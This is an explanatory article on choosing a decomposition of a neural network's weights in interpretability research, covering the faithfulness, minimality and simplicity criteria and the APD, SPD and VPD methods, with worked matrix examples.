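# Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity as criteria for choosing a decomposition of a neural network

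## Why a network's weights can be split in many ways

Parameter decomposition methods write a trained neural network's weights, the numbers set during training, as a sum of pieces, in the hope that a person can study one piece at a time and work out what it contributes. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to map a network's weights onto algorithms people can follow. Infinitely many collections of pieces add up to the same weights, so a researcher needs a reason to prefer one of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) proposed three criteria: the pieces should be faithful to the network, any one input should need only a few of them, and each should be simple.

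### Weights, activations and rank

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer sends the next a list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as an arrow, or vector, in a space with one dimension per number. A layer multiplies the incoming vector by a table of numbers, its weight matrix, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry of the function's output is called a neuron. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another and have weight matrices too. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every input.

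A network's parameter vector lists the entries of all its weight matrices in one long row. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a small language model in which 24 matrices contain about 28 million numbers. They remark that these numbers form a single vector with no obvious division into parts. A parameter component is a vector of the same length, and the components sum to the original vector. Each component may have nonzero entries in several layers.

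Within a single matrix the smallest useful piece has rank one. Such a matrix is the product $uv^\top$ of a column $u$ and a row $v^\top$, and its effect on an input $x$ is

$$uv^\top x = (v\cdot x)\,u .$$

A rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ takes the dot product of the input with $v$ and outputs that multiple of $u$. An input at right angles to $v$ therefore gives zero. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed. Researchers in this area call a rank-one piece of one weight matrix a subcomponent, and they can group several subcomponents into one parameter component.

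One can test whether the network uses a piece on a given input by ablating it, which means removing it or multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1. If the output stays the same, the network did not need the piece for that input.

### Neurons, heads and layers as units

A network is already divided into neurons, but Braun and colleagues argue that describing it neuron by neuron would be needlessly long. They also argue that the units of this description would be muddled, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. They grant that it would describe the network's behaviour with perfect accuracy.

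One explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) start from the idea that a network represents each feature, a property of the input such as being written in French, as a direction in its activation space. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. If features rarely occur together, a network can give each its own almost perpendicular direction and tolerate slight interference between them. In their smallest demonstration, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, it kept only the two most important. When each was absent nine times in ten, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of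 superposition* (2026) makes the same point with three colours in two dimensions, and appeals to the pigeonhole principle, by which a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

Neurons can respond to mixtures of features even without superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a rotation is enough. If the features' directions are exactly perpendicular but are rotated together away from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to a mixture, even though there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own.

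Attention heads and layers are also poor units for splitting a network. Braun and colleagues cite evidence that some representations span several heads or layers, and they give the hypothetical example of a network that stores the fact "The sky is blue" using neurons spread throughout it. Bushnaq and colleagues later split the attention layers of their language model into rank-one pieces and found that a typical piece spanned more than one head.

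### Substitutes built from activations

The most popular answer to polysemantic neurons leaves the weights alone and works on the activations. A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector $h$ at one place in the network, turns it into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(Uh+b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as the ReLU, and training fits the matrices $U$ and $D$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$. The columns of $D$ form a dictionary of directions, and $\hat h$ is a sum of the few directions that $z$ selects. Training rewards a close match between $h$ and $\hat h$ and penalises selecting many directions. The dictionary has far more entries than $h$ has dimensions, so it has room for features in superposition. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can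 replace the layer's computation.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are new models trained separately from the network, and the researchers who developed parameter decomposition object to this. *Paper Summary*, by Goodfire, the company where most of the recent work took place, argues that sparse autoencoders decode the inputs and outputs of the computation but leave the model itself unexplained. Transcoders do approximate the computation, but Bushnaq and colleagues note that they use functions of a different form from the network's own. It is therefore hard to trace a finding about a transcoder entry back to particular weights, or to use it to edit them precisely.

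A further difficulty is that a larger dictionary tends to break one entry into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Braun and colleagues imagine a layer that only applies one linear map. A transcoder for that layer can keep gaining narrower entries, each active on fewer inputs, although the layer itself has not changed. Pieces of the weights have less freedom because they must add up to the layer's actual map.

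These arguments come from the approach's inventors, and it has a shorter record so far than its rivals. Shi and colleagues list parameter decomposition as one of four families of methods for recovering features, and observe that its demonstrations remain smaller than those of activation dictionaries. Requiring the components to add up to the weights rules out many decompositions, but many others still meet the requirement.

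### One matrix, split two ways

The smallest case that shows this is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. It is the sum of two projections on the axes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part keeps the first coordinate of the input and deletes the second; the other part does the opposite. But the identity is equally the sum of two projections on the diagonals:

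$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four parts have rank one, and both sums are exact. The difference appears only when an input arrives.

| Input | What the two axis parts return | What the two diagonal parts return |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), on an axis | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
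| (2, 2), on a diagonal | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (2, 2) and (0, 0) |

If every input lies on one of the axes, the axis split needs only one part per input, because the other part returns zero and can be ablated without changing the output. The diagonal split needs both parts for every input, since removing either one makes (2, 0) come out as (1, 1) or (1, −1). If the inputs lie on the diagonals instead, the reverse holds. The matrix is the same in both cases, so the weights alone give no reason to prefer either split. A reason to prefer one comes from looking at the inputs and deciding that fewer parts per input is better.

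Any other pair of perpendicular lines also gives an exact split, so there is one for every angle of rotation. Three projections onto lines at 120 degrees to one another, each scaled by two thirds, also add up to the identity, so a split can have more parts than the matrix's rank. If the inputs spread over all directions, no pair of projections does better than any other, because nearly every input needs both parts.

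Thin data leave even more freedom. Let all inputs lie on the first axis only, and consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-c\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For every value of $c$, this is an exact sum of two rank-one parts and the inputs need only the first part, so the data don't determine $c$. The choice of $c$ matters for unfamiliar inputs. With $c=5$, for example, ablating the first part turns (0, 1) into (−5, 1). *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes the same problem in real networks. Decomposing a network using a narrow set of inputs constrains the parts only in the directions those inputs cover. The parts are arbitrary in the remaining directions, so ablating a part has unpredictable effects on other inputs.

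The identity matrix also comes up in experiments. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) inserted a 2 by 2 identity matrix in the middle of the pentagon network of Elhage and colleagues. Five directions in a plane cannot all lie along two perpendicular lines, so they expected nearly every input to need both parts of the matrix. Their method returned two rank-one pieces that sum to the identity. They comment that the pieces of a larger matrix that behaved the same way "need not align with any particular basis", since the network always uses them together. On that view, only the sum is meaningful, and a researcher should treat the whole matrix as one component of higher rank.

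The example leaves out the later layers, which also affect whether an input needs a part, because that depends on the network's final output. If the next layer didn't use the second coordinate, no input would need the second axis part, whatever the data.

### Three criteria, three methods

The criteria rest on Bushnaq and colleagues' explicit assumption that a typical network does not use all its machinery on every input, or at least not all of it equally. They say that without this, there would be no separable parts to find.

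- **Faithfulness**: the parts should add up to the network's actual weights.
- **Minimality**: the network should need as few parts as possible to process any one input.
- **Simplicity**: each part should contain as little computational machinery as possible.

Braun and colleagues motivate all three criteria by the principle that the shortest description is best. In the example, both splits of the identity are faithful and their parts are equally simple, so the choice between them depends on minimality, which can be judged only by using the data. Leaving the identity whole is also faithful and uses a single part on every input. Its only disadvantage is that this part is less simple, because it has rank two.

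Three successive methods turn the criteria into objectives a computer can optimise. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each part in APD is a full parameter vector, as large as the network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters, keeps the highest-scoring parts and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It needs a lot of memory and works only within a narrow range of settings, partly because researchers must guess in advance how many parts an input needs.

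Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published in June 2025, replaces the full-size vectors with rank-one subcomponents. It also replaces the guess with a small trained function that predicts each subcomponent's causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how necessary it is for processing a given input. SPD tests these predictions by ablating the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents by random amounts.

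Bushnaq and seven colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in a paper dated April 2026, which Goodfire put online in May. The method adds a search for the most damaging ablations and a penalty on parts that are active too often. It also distinguishes parameter faithfulness, which requires the parts to sum to the weights, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that ablating any combination of the unneeded parts leave the output unchanged. According to Vigouroux and Sharkey, VPD was the first of the three methods to decompose a whole transformer language model, the four-layer model with 28 million weights in its matrices.

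*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) describes a related method, local loss landscape decomposition, which also looks for rarely used directions among the weights but chooses them to reconstruct gradients instead of the weights.

APD, SPD and VPD all search by minimising a weighted sum of penalties, and someone has to set the weights. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria can trade off against one another, so in practice they quantify how much they care about each. Goodfire nevertheless concludes that pieces which meet the criteria are "real, computational structure". In a footnote to the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues are more guarded, remarking that one must first accept that networks beyond toy size have such mechanisms at all. With the identity matrix, counting parts per input did settle the choice between axes and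 diagonals, but only after someone had decided to use that count and which inputs to include. This leaves open whether the criteria determine which decomposition to prefer or only express a choice the analyst has already made.

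## Faithfulness to the weights and to the computation

A decomposition has parameter faithfulness if its parts add up exactly to the network's weights, as every split of the identity matrix in the previous section does. Researchers also use "faithful" in two other senses. In older work, a selected piece of a network is faithful if it performs a task as well as the whole network. Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter than either, because it requires that the unneeded parts can be ablated in any combination without changing the network's output. The difference matters because parts can match a network's behaviour and weights perfectly and still have nothing to do with how it works.

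### Reproducing behaviour

The older sense of faithfulness comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a selection of a network's existing units, such as attention heads, that together produce some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that the language model GPT-2 small uses to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that the sentence doesn't repeat. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

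To test the circuit, they ran the model with the other heads knocked out. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on its average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average still shows that a name is present, but not which one. They then defined three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains every unit the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant units. Minimality here applies to a whole task, whereas in parameter decomposition it applies to each input separately.

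A faithfulness score of this kind depends on which sentences and which replacement value are used. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an automated search for a circuit for the same task on GPT-2. The search used sentences with two people and produced a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections. The circuit's faithfulness score was 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

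Reproducing the behaviour also doesn't show what else in the network could produce it. Wang and colleagues found backup heads, which copy the right name to the output only when the experimenter has knocked out the heads that normally do so. Which heads a researcher finds therefore depends on which they have already removed. Wang and colleagues' circuit did better on their tests than a naive circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest one.

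### Adding up to the weights

Braun and colleagues point out that their criterion is stricter than faithfulness to behaviour. Components that sum to the network's weights must reproduce its behaviour when all of them are present, because together they are the network. But different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the weights but not the network's output.

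Write $\theta^*$ for the network's parameter vector and $P_1,\dots,P_C$ for the components. Apart from a constant factor, all three methods penalise the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the parts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\sum_i\Big(\theta^*_i-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_{c,i}\Big)^2 .$$

In APD and SPD this penalty only pulls the sum towards the weights, so a small error can remain. VPD makes the sum exact by definition. For each weight matrix $W^l$ it collects whatever the rank-one subcomponents miss into a leftover, the Delta component:

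$$\Delta^l = W^l-\sum_c u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top .$$

The subcomponents and the Delta component together equal the matrix throughout training. But the Delta component can have a rank above one, so it could hide a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore fix its causal importance at zero on every input and use the squared-error penalty, multiplied by ten million, to keep it small. At the end of training, the average squared entry of the Delta component was 0.0000024, which at that weighting made up about 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6. They report that the exact multiplier matters little, and they advise raising it tenfold at a time until the subcomponents alone, all fully present, reproduce the network almost perfectly.

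The sum covers only the weights that the researchers chose to decompose. APD and SPD treat the biases (the constants a layer adds to its result) as a single part that is active on every input. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model, they left out the matrices that turn tokens (words or fragments of words) into vectors and vectors back into predictions. These matrices contain more than half of the model's 67 million parameters.

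### An exact sum that explains nothing

Adding up to the weights is a weak requirement because one part can always absorb the difference. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a set of specialists. Suppose someone builds a separate set of weights for each task the network can perform, without any regard for how the network performs it. Call these $P_1,\dots,P_{C-1}$ and define one more part:

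$$P_C=\theta^*-\sum_{c=1}^{C-1}P_c .$$

The parts now sum to the network's weights, whatever the specialists contain, and on each task a single specialist is enough to match the network. A researcher who studied these parts would learn how the specialists work but nothing about the network.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues extend the idea to every training input. For each input $x$, they imagine a low-rank part $\theta_x$ which, used alone as the network's weights, gives the correct output on $x$. They assign it a causal importance of 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. A final part again makes up the difference and is not needed on any input. This final part counts as an ordinary component, so the Delta component and its penalty are both zero. The decomposition reproduces every training output, but it can be constructed without looking inside the network. It amounts to a lookup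 table of the training data and does not cover new inputs.

A version of the trick works on the 2 by 2 identity matrix. Treat the matrix as a complete network with only two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and invent a specialist for each:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&-3\\-5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ alone correctly returns (1, 0), and $B$ alone correctly returns (0, 1). The numbers 3 and 5 are arbitrary, and the remainder $R$ is whatever makes the three matrices sum to the identity. Keeping only the specialist for each input produces no errors and uses one rank-one part per input. The split along the axes does no better on either measure. So requiring an exact sum, correct outputs and few parts per input doesn't distinguish the invented specialists from the split that fits the data.

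Trained decompositions can exploit the same weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues sometimes measure how well the network performs when they keep only the subcomponents marked as important. They don't train on this measure. They say that if they did, near-perfect scores would be trivial to get in practice and would not mean that the decomposition had captured more of the network's computation.

### Ablation in any combination

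To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues require that the network still work when any selection of the unneeded parts is fully or partly removed, not only when all of them are removed at once.

Suppose that for each input $x$ someone has already named the active set, the parts that the network needs. Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if part $c$ belongs to this set and 0 otherwise, and write $f(x\,|\,\theta)$ for the network's output on $x$ with weights $\theta$. An ablation curve gives each part a multiplier $\gamma_c(x,t)$ that starts at 1 when $t=0$, never turns back, and arrives at $s_c(x)$ when $t=1$. The condition is that along every such curve

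$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_{c}\gamma_c(x,t)\,P_c\Big)\approx f(x\,|\,\theta^*)\qquad\text{for all } t\in[0,1].$$

The curve starts at the original network, with all parts present, and ends with only the active set. In between, each unneeded part shrinks at its own rate. Any choice of fractions for the unneeded parts lies on some curve, so the condition covers every combination. VPD's definition of mechanistic faithfulness expresses the same idea in terms of sets. It requires that, on a given input, any set of parts that includes the active ones be enough to compute the output.

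The invented specialists fail this test. Only $A$ is supposed to matter for the input (1, 0), but multiplying $B$ by $b$ and $R$ by $r$ gives the output $(1,\;5(b-r))$.

| Multiplier of $B$ | Multiplier of $R$ | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0), as in the original |
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 5) |
| 0 | 1 | (1, −5) |
| 0.5 | 0 | (1, 2.5) |

Removing both parts together leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone ruins it. On this input, $B$ contributes (0, 5) and $R$ contributes (0, −5), so they cancel only when both are present in equal measure. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same pattern to explain why removing all the unneeded parts together is too weak a test. Two parts that cancel look unnecessary as a pair, even though the network needs each one when the other is present, and the stricter condition counts both as needed.

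All three invented parts now count as needed on (1, 0) and, by the same reasoning, on (0, 1), while the axis split still needs only one part for each input. In larger networks, parts specialized for other inputs would have to be harmless in any number and any proportion. There is no reason to expect this of parts that someone invented without looking at the network.

Without a limit on the active set, any decomposition whose parts sum exactly to the weights can meet the condition, because a researcher can call every part necessary on every input and leave nothing to ablate. The condition also doesn't always determine the active set. If a backup head could fully replace the head it stands in for, a researcher could call either one necessary and the other removable.

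To knock out an attention head, Wang and colleagues had to choose a value to replace its output. Bushnaq and colleagues note that scaling a piece of the weights requires no replacement value. Scaling still involves a convention, though, because the multipliers run from 0 to 1 and not over some other range.

### Mechanisms that add up in weight space

The exact sum and the ablation-curve condition together define what Braun and colleagues call linear parameter decomposition. Even if a network has a unique set of mechanisms, this method can find them only if the mechanisms add together in weight space and do not interfere with one another when inactive. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity.

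The assumption requires only that idle parts don't change the network's output. A part meets this requirement if it reads directions at right angles to the current activations, or if it moves the input of a ReLU neuron from −3 to −2, since the neuron outputs zero either way. The network's function can still be nonlinear, and adding the weights of two parts generally doesn't add their outputs, because the network applies nonlinear functions such as the ReLU. The assumption would fail if one mechanism relied on the weights of another, for example to keep the input of a shared neuron just below zero. Removing the second mechanism would then damage the first, even on inputs where the second had no other role.

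Braun and colleagues checked the assumption on a small network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. They removed random combinations of idle components and found that the output did not change substantially, though later work showed that random combinations are a lenient test. Mathematical models of computation in superposition also satisfy the assumption, up to an error about as large as the noise that superposition causes. Braun and colleagues say that whether ordinary trained networks satisfy it is an empirical question.

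APD enforces the condition only at the two ends of the curve. Its faithfulness loss covers the start, where every component is present, and its minimality loss covers the end, where only the highest-scoring components remain. Testing all the combinations in between would take far too many runs, so APD uses gradient estimates of each component's effect instead. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also train the surviving components to match the network's hidden activations, because different computations can lead to the same output. They don't want a match everywhere, because idle components should, in theory, leave some noise in the hidden activations that the network later filters out. They describe the right balance as an open problem.

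### Combining explanations of single inputs

The strict condition has a practical purpose beyond excluding lookup tables. It allows researchers to join explanations of different inputs. Suppose the set $S_1$ is enough to explain the network's output on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ is enough for $x_2$. The union of the two sets contains everything in $S_1$, plus some parts that $x_1$ doesn't need. Since the presence of unneeded parts makes no difference,

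$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{c\in S_1}P_c\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{c\in S_1\cup S_2}P_c\Big),$$

and the same holds for $x_2$ with the roles reversed. One set of weights now accounts for both inputs.

This isn't possible with the invented specialists, because although $A$ explains (1, 0) and $B$ explains (0, 1), $A+B$ turns (1, 0) into (1, 5). The two axis parts add up to the identity, so together they handle both inputs correctly.

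Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine accounts of single inputs into accounts of narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets or choosing pronouns, and then into an account of the whole network. They say it is unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness it requires.

### Random masks

Checking every mixture of unneeded parts is impossible, because there are infinitely many. SPD checks a random sample of them during training. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use predicted causal importances $g_c$ in place of the yes-or-no active set. Training repeats these steps:

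1. Run the original network on an input and record its output.
2. Predict the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent for that input.
3. Draw a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, with every value equally likely.
4. Compute the masks $m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$.
5. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add up the results, and use the new matrices $W'$ in place of the originals.
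6. Run the altered network on the same input and measure how far its output has moved.

A subcomponent with a causal importance of 1 always gets a mask of 1 and stays intact. With an importance of 0, its mask can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and with an importance of 0.4, anywhere between 0.4 and 1. Adjusting the subcomponents and the predicted importances to keep the output still then minimises the stochastic reconstruction loss

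$$\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\Big(f(x\,|\,W),\;f\big(x\,|\,W'(r^{(s)})\big)\Big),$$

where $S$ is the number of random draws and $D$ measures the distance between two outputs. One draw per training step turned out to be enough, since each new step brings new masks. For small networks $D$ can be the squared difference. For language models, which output a probability for every possible next token, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the altered model gives it $q_i$, the KL divergence is $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$. It is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as the altered model gives less probability to tokens that the original considers likely.

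Masking all the matrices at once gives a noisy signal, so SPD adds a second loss that masks one layer at a time. This takes a lot of compute, because each matrix requires its own run of the network. VPD merges the two losses by masking a random number of matrices, from one to all of them, at each position in the text and leaving the others unchanged. This needs only one run.

SPD's masks could also fall slightly below zero, a side effect of a technique that kept training from stalling. The altered network then included a small negative multiple of a part instead of leaving the part out. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that negative masks made training unstable. When they kept the masks from going negative, most of the spurious splitting of subcomponents that the SPD paper had reported at high penalties disappeared.

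### Why random masks miss the worst case

If the stochastic loss reached exactly zero over enough random draws, it would enforce the condition perfectly, because an average of non-negative errors is zero only if no mask causes an error. In practice some error always remains, and the average is then weak evidence about the error of the worst mixture.

The specialists $A$ and $B$ show the gap on a small scale. On the input (1, 0), the error is $5(b-r)$, where $b$ and $r$ are the multipliers of $B$ and the remainder. If both multipliers are random, the squared error averages about 4.2. Keeping one part and removing the other gives the largest squared error, 25. With two parts, random draws come close to this worst case fairly often. But if the worst case requires a hundred multipliers to lie within 0.1 of particular extremes, the chance of drawing it is 1 in $10^{100}$. The VPD decomposition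 of a language model has far more than a hundred parts, with 38,912 subcomponents.

Training with random draws also almost never covers the case where nearly all the unneeded parts are removed, because their thousands of masks vary independently between 0 and 1 and so average close to one half. Bushnaq and colleagues compared two decompositions of the same language model that differed only in whether training included worst-case masks. Including them helped most when the random numbers $r_c$ were small, so that the unneeded parts were nearly absent.

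Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they had underestimated the importance of worst-case masks until they tried random masks on language models. They also extend the criticism to earlier methods that find subnetworks by learning which weights to mask, and consider it very unlikely that the resulting subnetworks are mechanistically faithful. Those methods usually apply only the learned mask and never test what happens if a discarded weight is only partly removed.

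### Adversarial masks

In VPD's search for the most damaging masks, the formula for the masks is the same as before, but an optimiser chooses the numbers $r_c$, which Bushnaq and colleagues call sources. The optimiser computes how the error would change if each source rose or fell slightly, moves all the sources in the direction that increases the error, and puts any source that has left the range from 0 to 1 back at the nearest end. It then repeats the process. It can't touch a subcomponent with a causal importance of 1, but it can remove any fraction of the Delta components. The resulting adversarial reconstruction loss is

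$$\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}=\max_{r}\;\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\Big(f(x_b\,|\,W),\;f\big(x_b\,|\,W'_b(r)\big)\Big),$$

for a batch of $B$ inputs. The search only approximates this maximum.

One of the two optimisations looks for mixtures that break the network, and the other changes the subcomponents and their importances until those mixtures no longer break it. A full search at every step would take too much compute, so during training the sources carry over from one batch to the next and receive only three updates per batch. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as efficient but not principled, since the search might get stuck on masks that have become harmless. For evaluation, they start a new search on each batch and run it for longer.

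They also keep the random masks and give the two losses equal weight. The random masks keep training from stalling early on and from concentrating on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones. At the last training step, the KL divergence was 0.24 under random masks and 0.57 under adversarial ones.

That adversary had only three updates per batch. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran a new search with more steps, on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each, the decomposition held up much less well.

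| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A guess that gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the model's vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277\approx10.8$. At 160 steps and beyond, the altered model has a higher KL divergence than this, although the search has changed only subcomponents that the decomposition marks as less than fully necessary. After 20 steps, the altered model's text is not complete nonsense. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust at 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" at 160 or more.

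On the strict definition, then, this decomposition isn't mechanistically faithful. The researchers suspect that much more robustness is achievable and blame part of the shortfall on their search method, which they call relatively primitive. One improvement they suggest is to concentrate on masks built from the active sets of other inputs in the batch. Those resemble the masks someone would use to combine explanations, where robustness has a clear purpose. The table gives only indirect evidence about robustness in that use, because the search could use mixtures that nobody combining explanations would try.

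### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement because it would exclude decompositions that seem correct. Their example comes from theoretical models of superposition, in which a network contains more circuits than neurons and uses only a few of them on any input. Each inactive circuit still adds a little interference, but these contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the network still works.

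An adversary that can choose any combination of circuits to remove can find faults that hardly matter, because it can avoid the cancellation that makes random masks miss real faults. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to some output. Their total is typically around 0.1 in size, and random masks would typically shift it by about 0.06. But an adversary can raise the total by about 5 by removing all the circuits with a negative contribution and keeping the rest. Nothing is wrong with the decomposition, because the circuits are real and the input doesn't use them in any ordinary sense. Yet a test that allows every combination would count thousands of them as necessary.

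Bushnaq and colleagues try to separate chance interference from systematic faults by making the adversary use the same sources for all the inputs in a batch. In the example, a mask tuned to the interference on one input has no special relation to the signs on another, so removing the same 5,000 circuits there would typically shift the output by only about 0.07. A systematic fault shows up on many inputs under a single mask. They illustrate the difference with an editor who wants to erase some of a model's knowledge of biology by masking parts that matter only in biology texts. If the mask happens to match the noise on some unrelated text, the model does worse on that text alone, but if the decomposition is systematically faulty, the edit could make the model worse on many texts that have nothing to do with biology.

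This remedy applies fully only to evaluation. During training, each position in each text of the batch has its own sources, although these persist when new texts replace old ones. The results in the table come from shared sources, so the collapse at 160 steps is hard to attribute to noise peculiar to one text. A search over nearly 39,000 subcomponents still has some room to adapt to a particular batch.

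Using rank-one subcomponents also makes the test stricter than necessary. The adversary can ablate two subcomponents separately even if they belong to the same larger component, whereas a test of the whole component would scale them together. In the identity example, $B$ and $R$ cancel on the input (1, 0), so scaling $B+R$ as a single part by any amount wouldn't change the output there, but on (0, 1) both this part and $A$ would be needed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether the extra strictness causes real trouble. If it does, they suggest grouping the subcomponents during training instead of afterwards.

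Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs. They propose that researchers consider which ablations they might realistically perform, and on which inputs, and require the decomposition to withstand those. An occasional failure outside that range would do little harm. The standard therefore depends on the task, since someone looking for rare failures would have reason to demand more robustness than someone making a routine edit. Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that the idle circuits in the superposition example play a small part in the computation. A description that omits them is only mostly faithful, but it is far shorter, and they think this usually justifies the omission.

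## Minimality, or how few parts each input needs

The ablation test in the previous section means little without a limit on how many parts a researcher may call necessary. Minimality sets this limit by requiring that each input need only a few parts. Counting those parts is hard because a part may matter only when certain others are missing, and there are too many combinations to try. APD and SPD therefore both rely on estimates.

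### Few per input or few overall

Minimality concerns the average number of parts the network needs per input, not the total number of parts. Leaving the network whole minimizes both at one, so the distinction matters only when something limits the size of the parts.

The first matrix of the pentagon network, which compresses five features into two dimensions, has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. Its rank is two, so if each part must have rank one, two parts are enough to build it, for example its two rows. Braun and colleagues point out that standard techniques such as singular value decomposition never return more parts than the rank. But an input with one feature uses one column, and nearly every column has nonzero entries in both rows, so nearly every such input needs both parts of the row split. Splitting the matrix by columns gives five parts, and an input with one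 feature needs only one of them. Minimality therefore favours the column split, even though it has more parts in total.

Two decompositions can have the same total number of parts but differ in how many each input needs. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, the podcast host Filan discussed an example with Sharkey, one of APD's inventors. In a hypothetical three-layer network, half of each layer serves one half of the data and the rest serves the other half. Cutting each layer in two gives six parts. Each input needs three of them if the cuts follow the division in the data, and all six if the cuts cross it.

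Filan also asked what stops a method from using separate parts for inputs that could share them. If one input uses parts 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, each uses three parts, the same number as if both used 1, 3 and 5. Sharkey replied that he does want few parts overall, and that training should encourage sharing because it averages its updates over many inputs. Filan couldn't see which term in the loss would have this effect. They agreed that if both inputs rely on the same machinery, training pulls both sets of parts towards it until they merge. This assumes that the network contains such machinery. The sum condition also helps somewhat, because two full copies of one mechanism would add up to twice its weights.

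Counting parts per input also gives no reason to separate things that every input uses together. Filan gave the example of a car's steering wheel and speedometer. Both are in use whenever someone drives, so treating them as one part lowers the count. Sharkey answered that this depends on what the car is for and who is driving, since a driver who ignores the speed could do without the speedometer. He agreed that a decomposition can distinguish two mechanisms only if the data include cases where one is used without the other.

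### How APD selects parts

For each batch of inputs, APD goes through the following steps:

1. Run the original network and record its outputs.
2. Compute the gradient of each output number with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which that number would change if each weight changed slightly.
3. Use the gradients to give every part a score, called its attribution.
4. Keep the $k$ parts with the highest scores and add them together.
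5. Run the network again with this sum in place of its weights.
6. Adjust the kept parts to bring the second output closer to the first.

If the network has $d$ output numbers $f_1,\dots,f_d$, the attribution of part $P_c$ on input $x$ is

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o(x\,|\,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}.$$

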